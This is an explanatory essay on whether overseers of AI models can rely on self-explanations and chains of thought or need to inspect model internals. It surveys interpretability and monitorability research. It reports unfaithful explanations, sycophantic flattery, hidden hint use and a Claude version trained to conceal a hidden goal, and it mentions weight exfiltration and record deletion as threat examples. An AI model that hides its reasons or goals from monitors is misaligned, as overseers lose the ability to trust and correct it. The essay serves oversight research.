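# Is it enough to ask AI models to explain themselves, or must overseers inspect their internals?

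## The question, and what an overseer can look at

Oversight of an AI model means that people, or tools acting for them, check what the model does and why, so that they can correct or stop it. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An overseer who wants to know why it gave a particular answer can ask it for its reasons, read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, or examine the numbers that the model's network computes along the way. The first two methods produce ordinary prose, while the third produces billions of numbers, and researchers have worked out what only some of them mean.

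David Bau, whose laboratory at Northeastern University studies the inside of neural networks, thinks that asking and reading are closer to each other than they look. Yascha Mounk interviewed him for the podcast *The Good Fight*, in an episode titled *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, and wanted to know how researchers get past a model's private notes to what goes on underneath. Bau first asked whether anyone needs to. Reading a model's internal monologue, he said, is "just a half step beyond asking models to explain themselves", because in the monologue the model is already constructing persuasive arguments to itself about what to do next. He then gave two situations in which that might not be enough. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

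1. A model's reply to the question "why did you do that?" and the monologue it writes before acting are both text that the model generates.
2. Models are becoming very complex, and there can be a gap between what they compute and what they ever put into words.
3. Developers train models to achieve goals. Models use words to reach those goals, and nothing in that arrangement requires the words to match the computation behind them.
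4. So either kind of text may leave out, or misstate, what produced the model's behaviour.
5. An overseer who needs to know what produced the behaviour therefore cannot always rely on the text, and has a reason to examine the internals too.

Complexity and training are separate worries. A model with no tendency to mislead could still compute much that it never writes down, and a fairly simple model could learn to write pleasing sentences that have little to do with its computation. Bau's example of the training worry was that models tell nearly every user that the question was brilliant, because they have learned that compliments help a conversation along.

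The argument establishes that text can be inadequate for oversight, but not how often it is. Bau still thinks the monologue is readable, gives some view of the model's reasoning, and is well worth auditing. The argument also doesn't establish that inspecting the internals would work better. That depends on whether researchers can read the internals correctly, which must be tested by experiment, like the other premises.

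### How a model produces text, and what training rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described how a model produces text for a lay audience in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (2025), a Lawfare podcast with Kevin Frazier and Jen Patja. The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a network of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, does a little addition, multiplication and thresholding, and passes on a new number. The network then outputs a score for every word that could follow. The model picks a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

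The neurons are arranged in layers, about fifty in the kind of model Bau had in mind. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. "Internals" refers to both the model's activations and its weights. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one position in the text. The weights are the numbers that determine how each neuron combines its inputs. They stay the same between conversations, while the activations change with every token.

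A chain of thought, also called a scratchpad or an internal monologue, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The model reads its earlier tokens each time it generates a new one, so this text can carry part of the computation instead of just describing it. The size of Bau's half step depends on how much of the computation the text carries.

The network learns its strategies through training, and no programmer writes them in. The kind of training that matters here is training by reward. As Bau put it, developers strengthen the network's connections when it gets an answer right and weaken them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. A reward based only on the result is called an outcome reward. If a developer uses one to train a model on mathematics problems, a page of clear working and a page of gibberish earn the same score when both end in the right number.

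According to Bau, today's chains of thought came out of such training, in which models learned to write down intermediate steps because doing so helped them solve more puzzles. Without further training, the text can drift between English, Chinese and private jargon, so developers train models to keep it readable. They also train models to avoid offensive or biased text, and Bau suspects that this cleans up the wording of the chain of thought without necessarily changing the underlying computation.

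### Five sources of evidence

Mounk distinguished four levels of a model: its answer, the thinking it shows the user, a scratchpad hidden from the public, and the process underlying all three. An overseer can also ask the model to explain itself, which provides a fifth source of information.

Anyone who uses a model sees its final answer. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the equivalent is the record of what it did, such as the files it changed and the messages it sent. This evidence is useful because an overseer can often check a result without any theory of how the model reached it.

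A self-explanation is the answer a model gives when asked why it produced an output or took an action. It is easy to get, since anyone who can talk to the model can request one, but it comes from the same model as the output it describes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, discusses Sarkar's argument that a model generates them without access to information about how it made the prediction. The paper also warns that asking for an explanation may alter the decision, since such requests have changed how accurate models are. An overseer who asks for an answer and an explanation together may therefore not see the decision the model would otherwise have made.

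Users of commercial products often see a third thing, a display of the model's "thinking", which is easily mistaken for the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, the displayed text is a summary written by a different model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, omit even the summary unless the programmer asks for it. No setting returns the raw text. The customer's software receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, to send back on the next turn, and several of the models may refuse a user who tries to extract the reasoning through the ordinary reply. Access used to be wider. According to Anthropic's earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, while customers of the Claude 4 models received summaries and had to contact the sales team for more.

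The raw chain of thought is therefore mostly evidence for the developer, though outsiders can read it where a company releases a model's weights for others to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells firms that serve gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to return the raw text by default, but says OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Whether "we" can read a model's reasoning thus depends on who "we" are. A hospital, regulator or journalist using a hosted model generally sees only a summary written by another model, which is unlikely to restore anything missing from the original.

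Whoever runs a model's weights can also record its internals, because every number in the computation is on a chip in a data centre. Neuroscientists have no such access to a living brain. Bau called this an embarrassment of data, since a neuroscientist may need five years to study a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. The difficulty is making sense of those signals, which Bau reduces to asking what information the network holds and which of that information it uses.

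Philosophers argued over a version of this choice long before language models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the 1970s programme of "radical interpretation", which asked how an interpreter who starts from nothing could work out what a person believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. An overseer with four kinds of text is in the position of Davidson's interpreter. One with the weights is in the position of Lewis's, who has all the data that could help but must still work out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings from it.

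### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, in which a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare the explanation against.

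Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, follow Guan and colleagues in defining monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor may be a person or another model. The property may be an outcome (does this code cheat on its tests?), a process (did the model use a certain theorem?) or an influence (did a hint in the question sway the answer?). *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor that reads the chain of thought with a baseline, the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. If both do equally well, the chain of thought has not helped the monitor.

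Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the two. For monitorability, it requires only that whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in a form the monitor can read. Bürger and colleagues likewise ask only for the key factors, because a chain of thought that reported every influence would amount to a transcript of the whole forward pass.

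A medical case from their experiments shows how the three properties differ. They gave open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families a difficult diagnosis task and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given patient attribute, such as sex, in the record. In an invented example, the model is correct in 50 of 100 runs with the attribute and 40 of 100 without it. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20 percent, would then be due in part to the attribute. If *p*₁ is the rate of correct answers with the attribute and *p*₀ the rate without it, this minimum share is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. The chains of thought should mention the influence at least that often. The monitorability score is the rate at which they do mention it divided by the minimum share, capped at 1. If only 2 percent of the chains mentioned it, the score would be 0.1.

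In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that the model could reach only by writing out its reasoning, and the reasoning almost never acknowledged it. A doctor might find such reasoning plausible as it moves from symptoms and laboratory values to a diagnosis, and might be able to predict the diagnosis from it. But the reasoning would be unfaithful by omission, and it would not show the doctor whether sex had affected the diagnosis. Sex may be a good clue to a disease, but an overseer has to worry that the reasoning could omit a bad clue in the same way.

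### Enough for what?

Whether text is "enough" depends on the job, and overseers have at least four.

Overseers want to predict behaviour, and for that purpose an explanation that leads to correct forecasts is good enough, even if the actual mechanism is rather different. Trial and error also helps, up to a point. Batson gave the example of a model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have seen that exact question in training, and overseers can't tell which from the answer alone. A model that worked it out is more likely to be right about a pairing it has never seen.

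Finding the reason for a single decision is a different task, and it matters most to the person the decision affects. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage assessments, which keeps opaque models out of that work. Bau's own example was a model that refuses a woman a loan and outputs a statement that it did not consider her sex. In such a case, a plausible explanation is of little use unless it is also faithful. A single case is also harder to settle than a pattern. The comparison that Bürger and colleagues ran shows that sex influenced at least a certain share of a batch of answers, but it cannot identify which ones.

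Overseers may also need to detect a concealed aim, which the model may have reason to keep out of its text. Amodei compares asking a model about such an aim to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but is unreliable. Text can still help, because one unguarded sentence in a chain of thought is enough to start an investigation. Internals can also be ambiguous. Chalmers observes that an overseer who finds the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a network does not yet know whether the network represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even the complete proposition doesn't show whether the system has it as a goal, believes it, or is only supposing it. Overseers need to know the system's goals and beliefs about the world, which they can't get from a list of active concepts alone.

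The hardest thing to show is that a model has no hidden aim. An honest model and a careful deceiver could both produce a spotless chain of thought, so a search that finds nothing is only strong evidence if it would probably have found a hidden aim had there been one. Amodei hopes eventually for a "brain scan" that would very probably catch tendencies to lie or to seek power. Anthropic's researchers identified over 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model of its day, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, they had found about 3 percent of the model's features at best. A goal may also be inactive during an inspection. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it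 would encode in its weights. An overseer could therefore record every activation in a conversation and still miss an aim that the conversation never activated.

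## What a model's own explanation can and cannot tell

When a user asks a model "why did you do that?", the computation that produced the action is already over. The model answers as it would any other question, by running a new forward pass on the transcript for each token of its explanation.

Those new passes can draw on three kinds of information. The transcript contains the task, the model's answer and any reasoning it wrote down. The weights hold what the model has learned from human writing about how people explain such tasks. The model can also use activations from earlier in the text through attention, which lets the computation at each position read from the positions before it. Some of those activations helped produce the answer. An outsider can read the same transcript and also knows how people usually explain a sum or a diagnosis, so only the earlier activations give the model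 privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its text does not have.

A model has only partial access to its earlier computation. At each layer, attention reads only what the network had computed for earlier positions by the same depth. If the model worked something out in its last few layers, a later pass can pick it up only in those same layers, when little of the network remains to turn it into words. Some choices also have no reason in the activations, because the software that runs a model often picks at random among the high-scoring tokens.

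Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a guessing game to show how a model can report a choice it never made. A user tells the model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". A few turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. Suppose someone plays this game many times, always taking the top-scoring token until the last question and picking at random only for the final answer. The model's state is identical in every game up to that question, yet the numbers it reveals can differ, so no game can have had its own secret number before then. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of the reason for it, as proof that the choice or reason existed earlier. Models may sometimes hold such choices or reasons in their activations, but their reports can't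 establish that they do.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that healthy people, asked why they preferred one item to another, gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had decided. Patients with certain brain lesions confidently give false explanations of their own behaviour, which neuropsychologists call confabulation. They are not lying, because they believe their explanations. Similarly, a model's false explanation of itself does not prove that the model is hiding something.

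### How Claude added 36 and 59

To tell when a model's explanation of a computation is wrong, researchers need independent evidence about the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers got such evidence by tracing which features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its answer when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

They found paths that worked in parallel. One path estimated the sum roughly, and another worked out its last digit. Batson, who explained the result to Frazier and colleagues, compared the last-digit path to the addition table that people memorise at school, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The two results together give the answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95. This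 method doesn't carry a 1 from one column to the next.

Asked how it got 95, however, the model described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

Batson attributes this mismatch to how models are trained. A model in training might have to complete a sentence about one event in 1971 and another 17 years later. It has to produce 1988 immediately, without writing out any steps. Training strengthens whatever internal method gets the year right, and no text specifies what that method should be. The model learns what an explanation of addition looks like from other passages, in which people describe carrying. Nothing in training compares the explanation with the method, so a model can become good at both while the two have little to do with each other.

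None of this requires a motive to deceive, and the sum was a very simple task. It is unclear whether the model was unable to read its own method from its earlier activations, or could read it but had never learned to put it into words. More training would help only in the second case. Anthropic also estimates that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and warns that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

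### Do stated reasons match the choices?

People rarely write about parallel addition, so perhaps a model should be better at explaining decisions that depend on things people often discuss. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested this with choices such as between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on every attribute. The language model had to choose one and then name the attribute that had mattered most.

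Freedman and Toni used language models' choices on 400 problems to estimate how heavily each model weighed each attribute. They calculated an attribute's contribution to a choice by multiplying its weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. In an invented example, drug A is one grade better on efficacy, which has a weight of 1.0, and drug B is two grades better on safety, which has a weight of 0.7. The contributions are 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so the formula predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

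On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4 percent of the choices, but the attribute the language model named matched the formula's main driver only 61.0 percent of the time. That rate ranged from 36.8 percent for GPT-5-nano on software decisions to 85.2 percent for GPT-5-mini on policy decisions with more reasoning switched on. The stated reasons weren't arbitrary, though, because when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models rarely named it.

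The explanations may not be to blame for every mismatch, since the formula got a fifth of the choices wrong and Freedman and Toni do not claim that it reveals the true reasons. Another of their results seems more important. They opened a fresh conversation with the same model and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The top-scoring attribute matched the formula's driver 61.3 percent of the time. So the model was no better at identifying what drove a choice it had just made than it was when looking at the problem afresh. The stated reason may often be the model's general opinion about what matters in such cases, which is informative but not a record of the particular decision.

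Models' explanations of their mistakes can sound especially insightful. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which answer came from a teenage author, then learned the truth and had to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4's explanations contained some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model's, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence when it judged the texts blind. The paper takes this as a reason to read such explanations as plausible text rather than a readout of the process behind the judgement, though that inference may be too quick.

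If a model relies on stereotypes and then says so, its explanation is correct. But the result does show that a perceptive explanation of an error isn't evidence of good judgement. The model had also seen the right answer before it explained its error, and anyone reading the transcript at that point could have guessed that a stereotype was to blame.

### Testing explanations by prediction

Since nobody has a list of a model's true reasons, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations by what an observer can do with them. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs. The test has four steps:

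1. A model receives a case, such as a patient's record, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a counterfactual, a similar case that differs in a few details.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original case, the first model's answer and the counterfactual. It predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
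4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀). For example, if a predictor gets 70 of 100 counterfactuals right without explanations and 79 with them, its errors fall from 30 to 21, so the NSG is 9/30, or 30 percent. A score of 100 percent means perfect prediction with explanations, zero means the explanations left accuracy unchanged, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

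Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, paired cases differed in at most two features. Explanations helped the predictors for every model tested. The NSG ranged from 11.0 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for a small Gemma model. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, which removed about a third of their errors.

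The NSG rose steadily with model size across the six Qwen models, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models, and extra reasoning made little difference. In the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped predictors more than the raw chains of thought did, though the chains of thought were over five times as long. A short answer to a direct question can evidently be a better guide to a model's criteria than a long chain of thought, at least when the model has no reason to mislead.

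The size of the gain depends partly on which model is predicting. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often answers would change. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a new answer in 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20 percent. Gemini 3 Flash made that mistake less often to begin with, and its overall accuracy rose by only 4.8 points, from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, compared with 11.9 points for Qwen3-32B. By the NSG formula, explanations removed about 34 percent of Qwen's errors and 23 percent of Gemini's. A capable overseer may therefore gain less from explanations than the headline figures suggest.

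### Whose explanation helps?

An explanation could help a predictor just by setting out the obvious considerations, without containing any inside information. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

Other models' explanations did nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with other models'. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0 and 33.2 percent. Across the five families, a model's own explanation added 1.7 to 4.3 points over another model's explanation of the same answer, which therefore gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. One likely reason is that models trained on similar text weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

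The remaining tenth is small, but it was statistically significant in every family. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence of privileged access. The Gemma models write no separate chain of thought, so their advantage can't come from having read one. But it may not come from the activations behind the original answer either. A model explains itself using the same weights that will decide the next case, so it could state the criteria it generally applies without using any trace of the earlier decision. The fresh-conversation result from Freedman and Toni would be consistent with this. Either way, the model's explanation contains something that another model's does not, but it would be a report on what happened only if the model had access to the earlier activations.

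### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors got the counterfactual wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9 percent for the commercial models. The count probably overstates the harm, because it includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

One of the examples is hard to excuse in that way. GPT-5.2 considered a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. It chose to keep going, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, which its stated principle concealed. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

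This pattern was unusual. In the income data, misleading explanations were more likely when task-relevant features such as education were changed, but not when a person's race, sex or age was. In the breast cancer data, the main such feature was whether the patient had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to explain how they use such features, and are not hiding a social bias. The NSG also differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8 percent on diabetes and 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model scored −30.4 percent, meaning that predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

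### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. It mainly criticizes tests that alter an input and check how the output changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a typical one. The researcher inserts text into the input and records whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the insertion. The score is the correlation between the two across many examples, so a model does well if it mentions insertions that changed its decision and leaves out those that didn't.

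According to the position paper, such tests rest on assumptions that fail for language models. One is that a change in the output reflects a change in the reasoning, but a model can give different answers to an identical input. Another is that similar inputs are similar for the model too, but removing a comma can change its answer. A third is that each part of the input contributes separately, but models often combine the parts or ignore them and answer from general knowledge. An unnatural insertion can also trigger odd behaviour, such as a refusal.

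The paper reports no experiments, but the work of Mayne and colleagues allows a partial check of its objections. To measure the effect of randomness, they ran two models repeatedly and calculated the highest NSG any predictor could reach given how much the answers varied. For Qwen3-32B, the maximum was 77.8 percent and the actual NSG was 35.6 percent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Random variation explains some of the shortfall from 100 percent, but less than half in both models.

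Qwen3-32B scored between 26.3 and 29.9 percent across three different wordings of the task's introduction, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that general phrasing has little effect on the score, though the comparison didn't test tiny changes such as a missing comma. It also can't show whether asking for an explanation alters the decision, a related concern in the paper. The models explained themselves as part of the task, so the results may not carry over to decisions they make without being asked to explain.

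The objection about separate contributions is much weaker against NSG, because the counterfactuals come from real records, several features can change together, and the predictor can use everything in the explanation about how they interact. If a model ignores the record and answers from general knowledge, but its explanation cites the patient's age as a reason, predictors will expect changes that don't occur, and the model's score will rightly fall. The position paper accepts that such a case would be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

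So the objections count heavily against crude insertion tests and only lightly against NSG. I would add a different problem.

 

NSG measures how much an explanation improves forecasts of a model's answers, which is evidence of faithfulness but not the same thing. Suppose that a model judges income by education but explains its answers by occupation. Because the two tend to go together in real records, the explanation will often lead to the right forecast for the wrong reason. In the addition case, an observer who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer to 36 + 58, but so will an observer who can add and has no explanation. The NSG would be zero even if the explanation were true.

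### Which jobs can asking do?

Of the overseer's four jobs, self-explanations help most with predicting behaviour. They improve forecasts for cases similar to the one explained, and help less as the cases become less similar. A model's stated confidence helps to show when to rely on them. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model had expressed high confidence and by 4.5 points when it had expressed low confidence, even though confidence was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. An overseer who can run the model on a new case doesn't need to forecast the result, but nobody can run every case, and an explanation suggests which ones to try.

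An explanation of a single decision is a hypothesis to check. If a lending model's explanation rules out the applicant's sex as a factor, the lender can change the sex on the application and run the model again, just as swapping the men and women exposed GPT-5.2's stated principle. The applicant usually can't run this test and has only the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that people often find explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. It suggests treating explanations as arguments for a person to assess. A medical model, for example, could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can judge the argument without knowing whether it describes the model's computation.

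Asking works much less well for detecting a concealed aim. Admissions are useful, and developers may be able to make them more common by training models to describe themselves accurately. But Anthropic mentions a version of Claude that its researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal, and it was reluctant to reveal that goal when they asked directly. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the researchers leave open how far their results apply to models that have one.

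Asking a model whether it has a hidden aim cannot show that it has none, since an honest model and a deceptive one can give the same denial. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

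## Why reading the chain of thought is more than asking, and how much more

Changing a chain of thought can change the model's decision, because the model reads that text while it works towards an answer, whereas deleting a self-explanation would leave the decision it describes unchanged. When Bau called reading the chain of thought a half step beyond asking, he was in effect estimating how much this difference matters. Experiments suggest that its importance varies a great deal from task to task.

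### Why some reasoning has to be written down

Later passes can use attention to read a result only in layers above the one that computed it, so a result computed late leaves them few layers to build on it. To make the result available from layer 1, the model has to write it as a token, which the next pass reads as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory for this reason.

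Suppose a puzzle has 200 clues, each giving the location of the next, and following a clue takes a model at least one layer. A fifty-layer model can't reach the end in one pass, but it can if it writes down its position as it goes. In general, a model with *L* layers can perform at most about *L* dependent steps before it writes anything. If it writes *T* tokens first, the limit rises to about *L* × (*T* + 1), and any chain of steps longer than *L* has to pass through the text somewhere. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* credits Emmons and colleagues with the same conclusion, that on sufficiently difficult tasks the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation.

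Korbak and colleagues' second claim is that people can by default understand what the model writes. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. They expect the writing to be understandable because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

Much of the reasoning that models write isn't necessary. A model may also reason at length about a question it could have answered at once, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud. An overseer can learn from that text too, but it offers less security than reasoning the model needs to complete the task, because the model could stop writing it and do just as well.

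Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text may omit the part that matters to overseers. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's newest model, compares the chain of thought to a notebook kept by a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read it. The revolutionary can usefully write down train times without mentioning the revolution. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text on a hard task could contain only innocent-looking reasoning. They also leave open whether the worst harms require hard reasoning. Copying a model's weights to an outside server unnoticed probably takes a long plan, but an agent that already has permission to delete a company's records can do so with very little reasoning.

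### Text can shape the answer and still mislead

Barez, Wu and colleagues make the best-developed case against trusting this text in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. They object that a chain of thought can be causal without being faithful. It is causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. To be faithful, it must also be sound and disclose everything relevant that led to the answer. The necessity argument shows only that some of the text is causal.

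In one of their examples, a model works out a triangle's longest side as 16, when the correct figure is 13, and then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have reached the wrong answer, so the model must have done part of the computation outside them. In another, researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12.

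The deletion is weak evidence about hard tasks, because a model can recall that square root without writing anything. Barez and colleagues also point out that networks often contain redundant routes to an answer, so when a researcher blocks one, another can take over. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the deleted step. A changed answer can also mislead, because edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write and may simply disrupt its reasoning. A researcher could avoid this second problem by having the model write many replacements for the step and comparing the answers that follow, but the redundant routes would remain.

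Experiments with filler are a more direct challenge, because they suggest that the words in a chain of thought may matter less than the extra computation they make room for. Barez and colleagues cite work in which adding meaningless tokens, such as rows of dots, before the answer let models solve problems they had previously failed. Dots give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, which may account for some of the benefit of writing. But a row of dots is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't return an intermediate result to the first layer, and it couldn't get a fifty-layer model through the 200 clues.

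Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without checking it. Korbak and colleagues recommend reading it as one imperfect layer of safety, and Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers. The remaining disagreement is largely about how complete the text has to be. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. Its written reasoning is incomplete and so not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. This defence covers only gaps the reader can fill, and a reader can't fill in an influence on the model that they don't know about.

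### Planted hints

Researchers test for such influences by planting them, much as in insertion tests of self-explanations. They usually add a hint that points to one answer of a multiple-choice question, then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Barez and colleagues describe an early version from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' explanations never mentioned the arrangement. These models had no special training in reasoning and wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to.

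In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on models trained to reason before answering. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes the 25 percent as the low end, for some types of hint. In one case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem hinted that the answer was 4, and the model produced a derivation with invented arithmetic that ended in 4.

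Training models to reason seems to make them disclose hints more often. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. R1's two scores, 39 and 59 percent, also show how much the result depends on which hints researchers use and how they score the text.

These tests show that a model's written reasoning can omit a decisive influence on its answer. They can't show whether a model could leave out reasoning it needs, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues make the same criticism of faithfulness tests in general, which mostly use simple questions and don't distinguish reasoning a model must write out to solve a problem from reasoning it merely tends to write out. A low score on a hint test is therefore evidence about what models tend to include in their reasoning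 when they don't have to.

The scores can also be too generous. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) scores hints against the same minimum share that Bürger and colleagues used in the diagnosis task. Suppose a model follows a hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It will give the hinted answer in 85 percent of runs with the hint and 25 percent without it, so the minimum share is 60/85, or 71 percent. The hint actually determined 80/85, or 94 percent, of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a perfect score.

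### What the reasoning contains and the answer leaves out

To compare models' reasoning with their final answers, Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six types of misleading hint. He kept the 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords, such as "professor" when the hint appealed to an authority or "leaked" when the hint came from a stolen answer key.

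A keyword appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of the responses, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer in 19.6 percent of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash did so in 94.7 percent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword, although 93 percent of its reasoning texts did. Models usually cited a professor's opinion in both texts, but when the hint was illicit information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 62.7 percent of cases.

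Keyword matching can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting to relying on it. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then arrives at C through its own mistake would count as acknowledging the hint. Young calls the method conservative because it misses paraphrases, but words on his list such as "pattern" and "source" can easily appear for unrelated reasons over thousands of tokens of reasoning, which would inflate the figure for the longer text. In related work, he found that the choice of scoring method alone could shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The direction of the result is probably right, because the opposite pattern almost never occurred, but the size of the gap is less certain.

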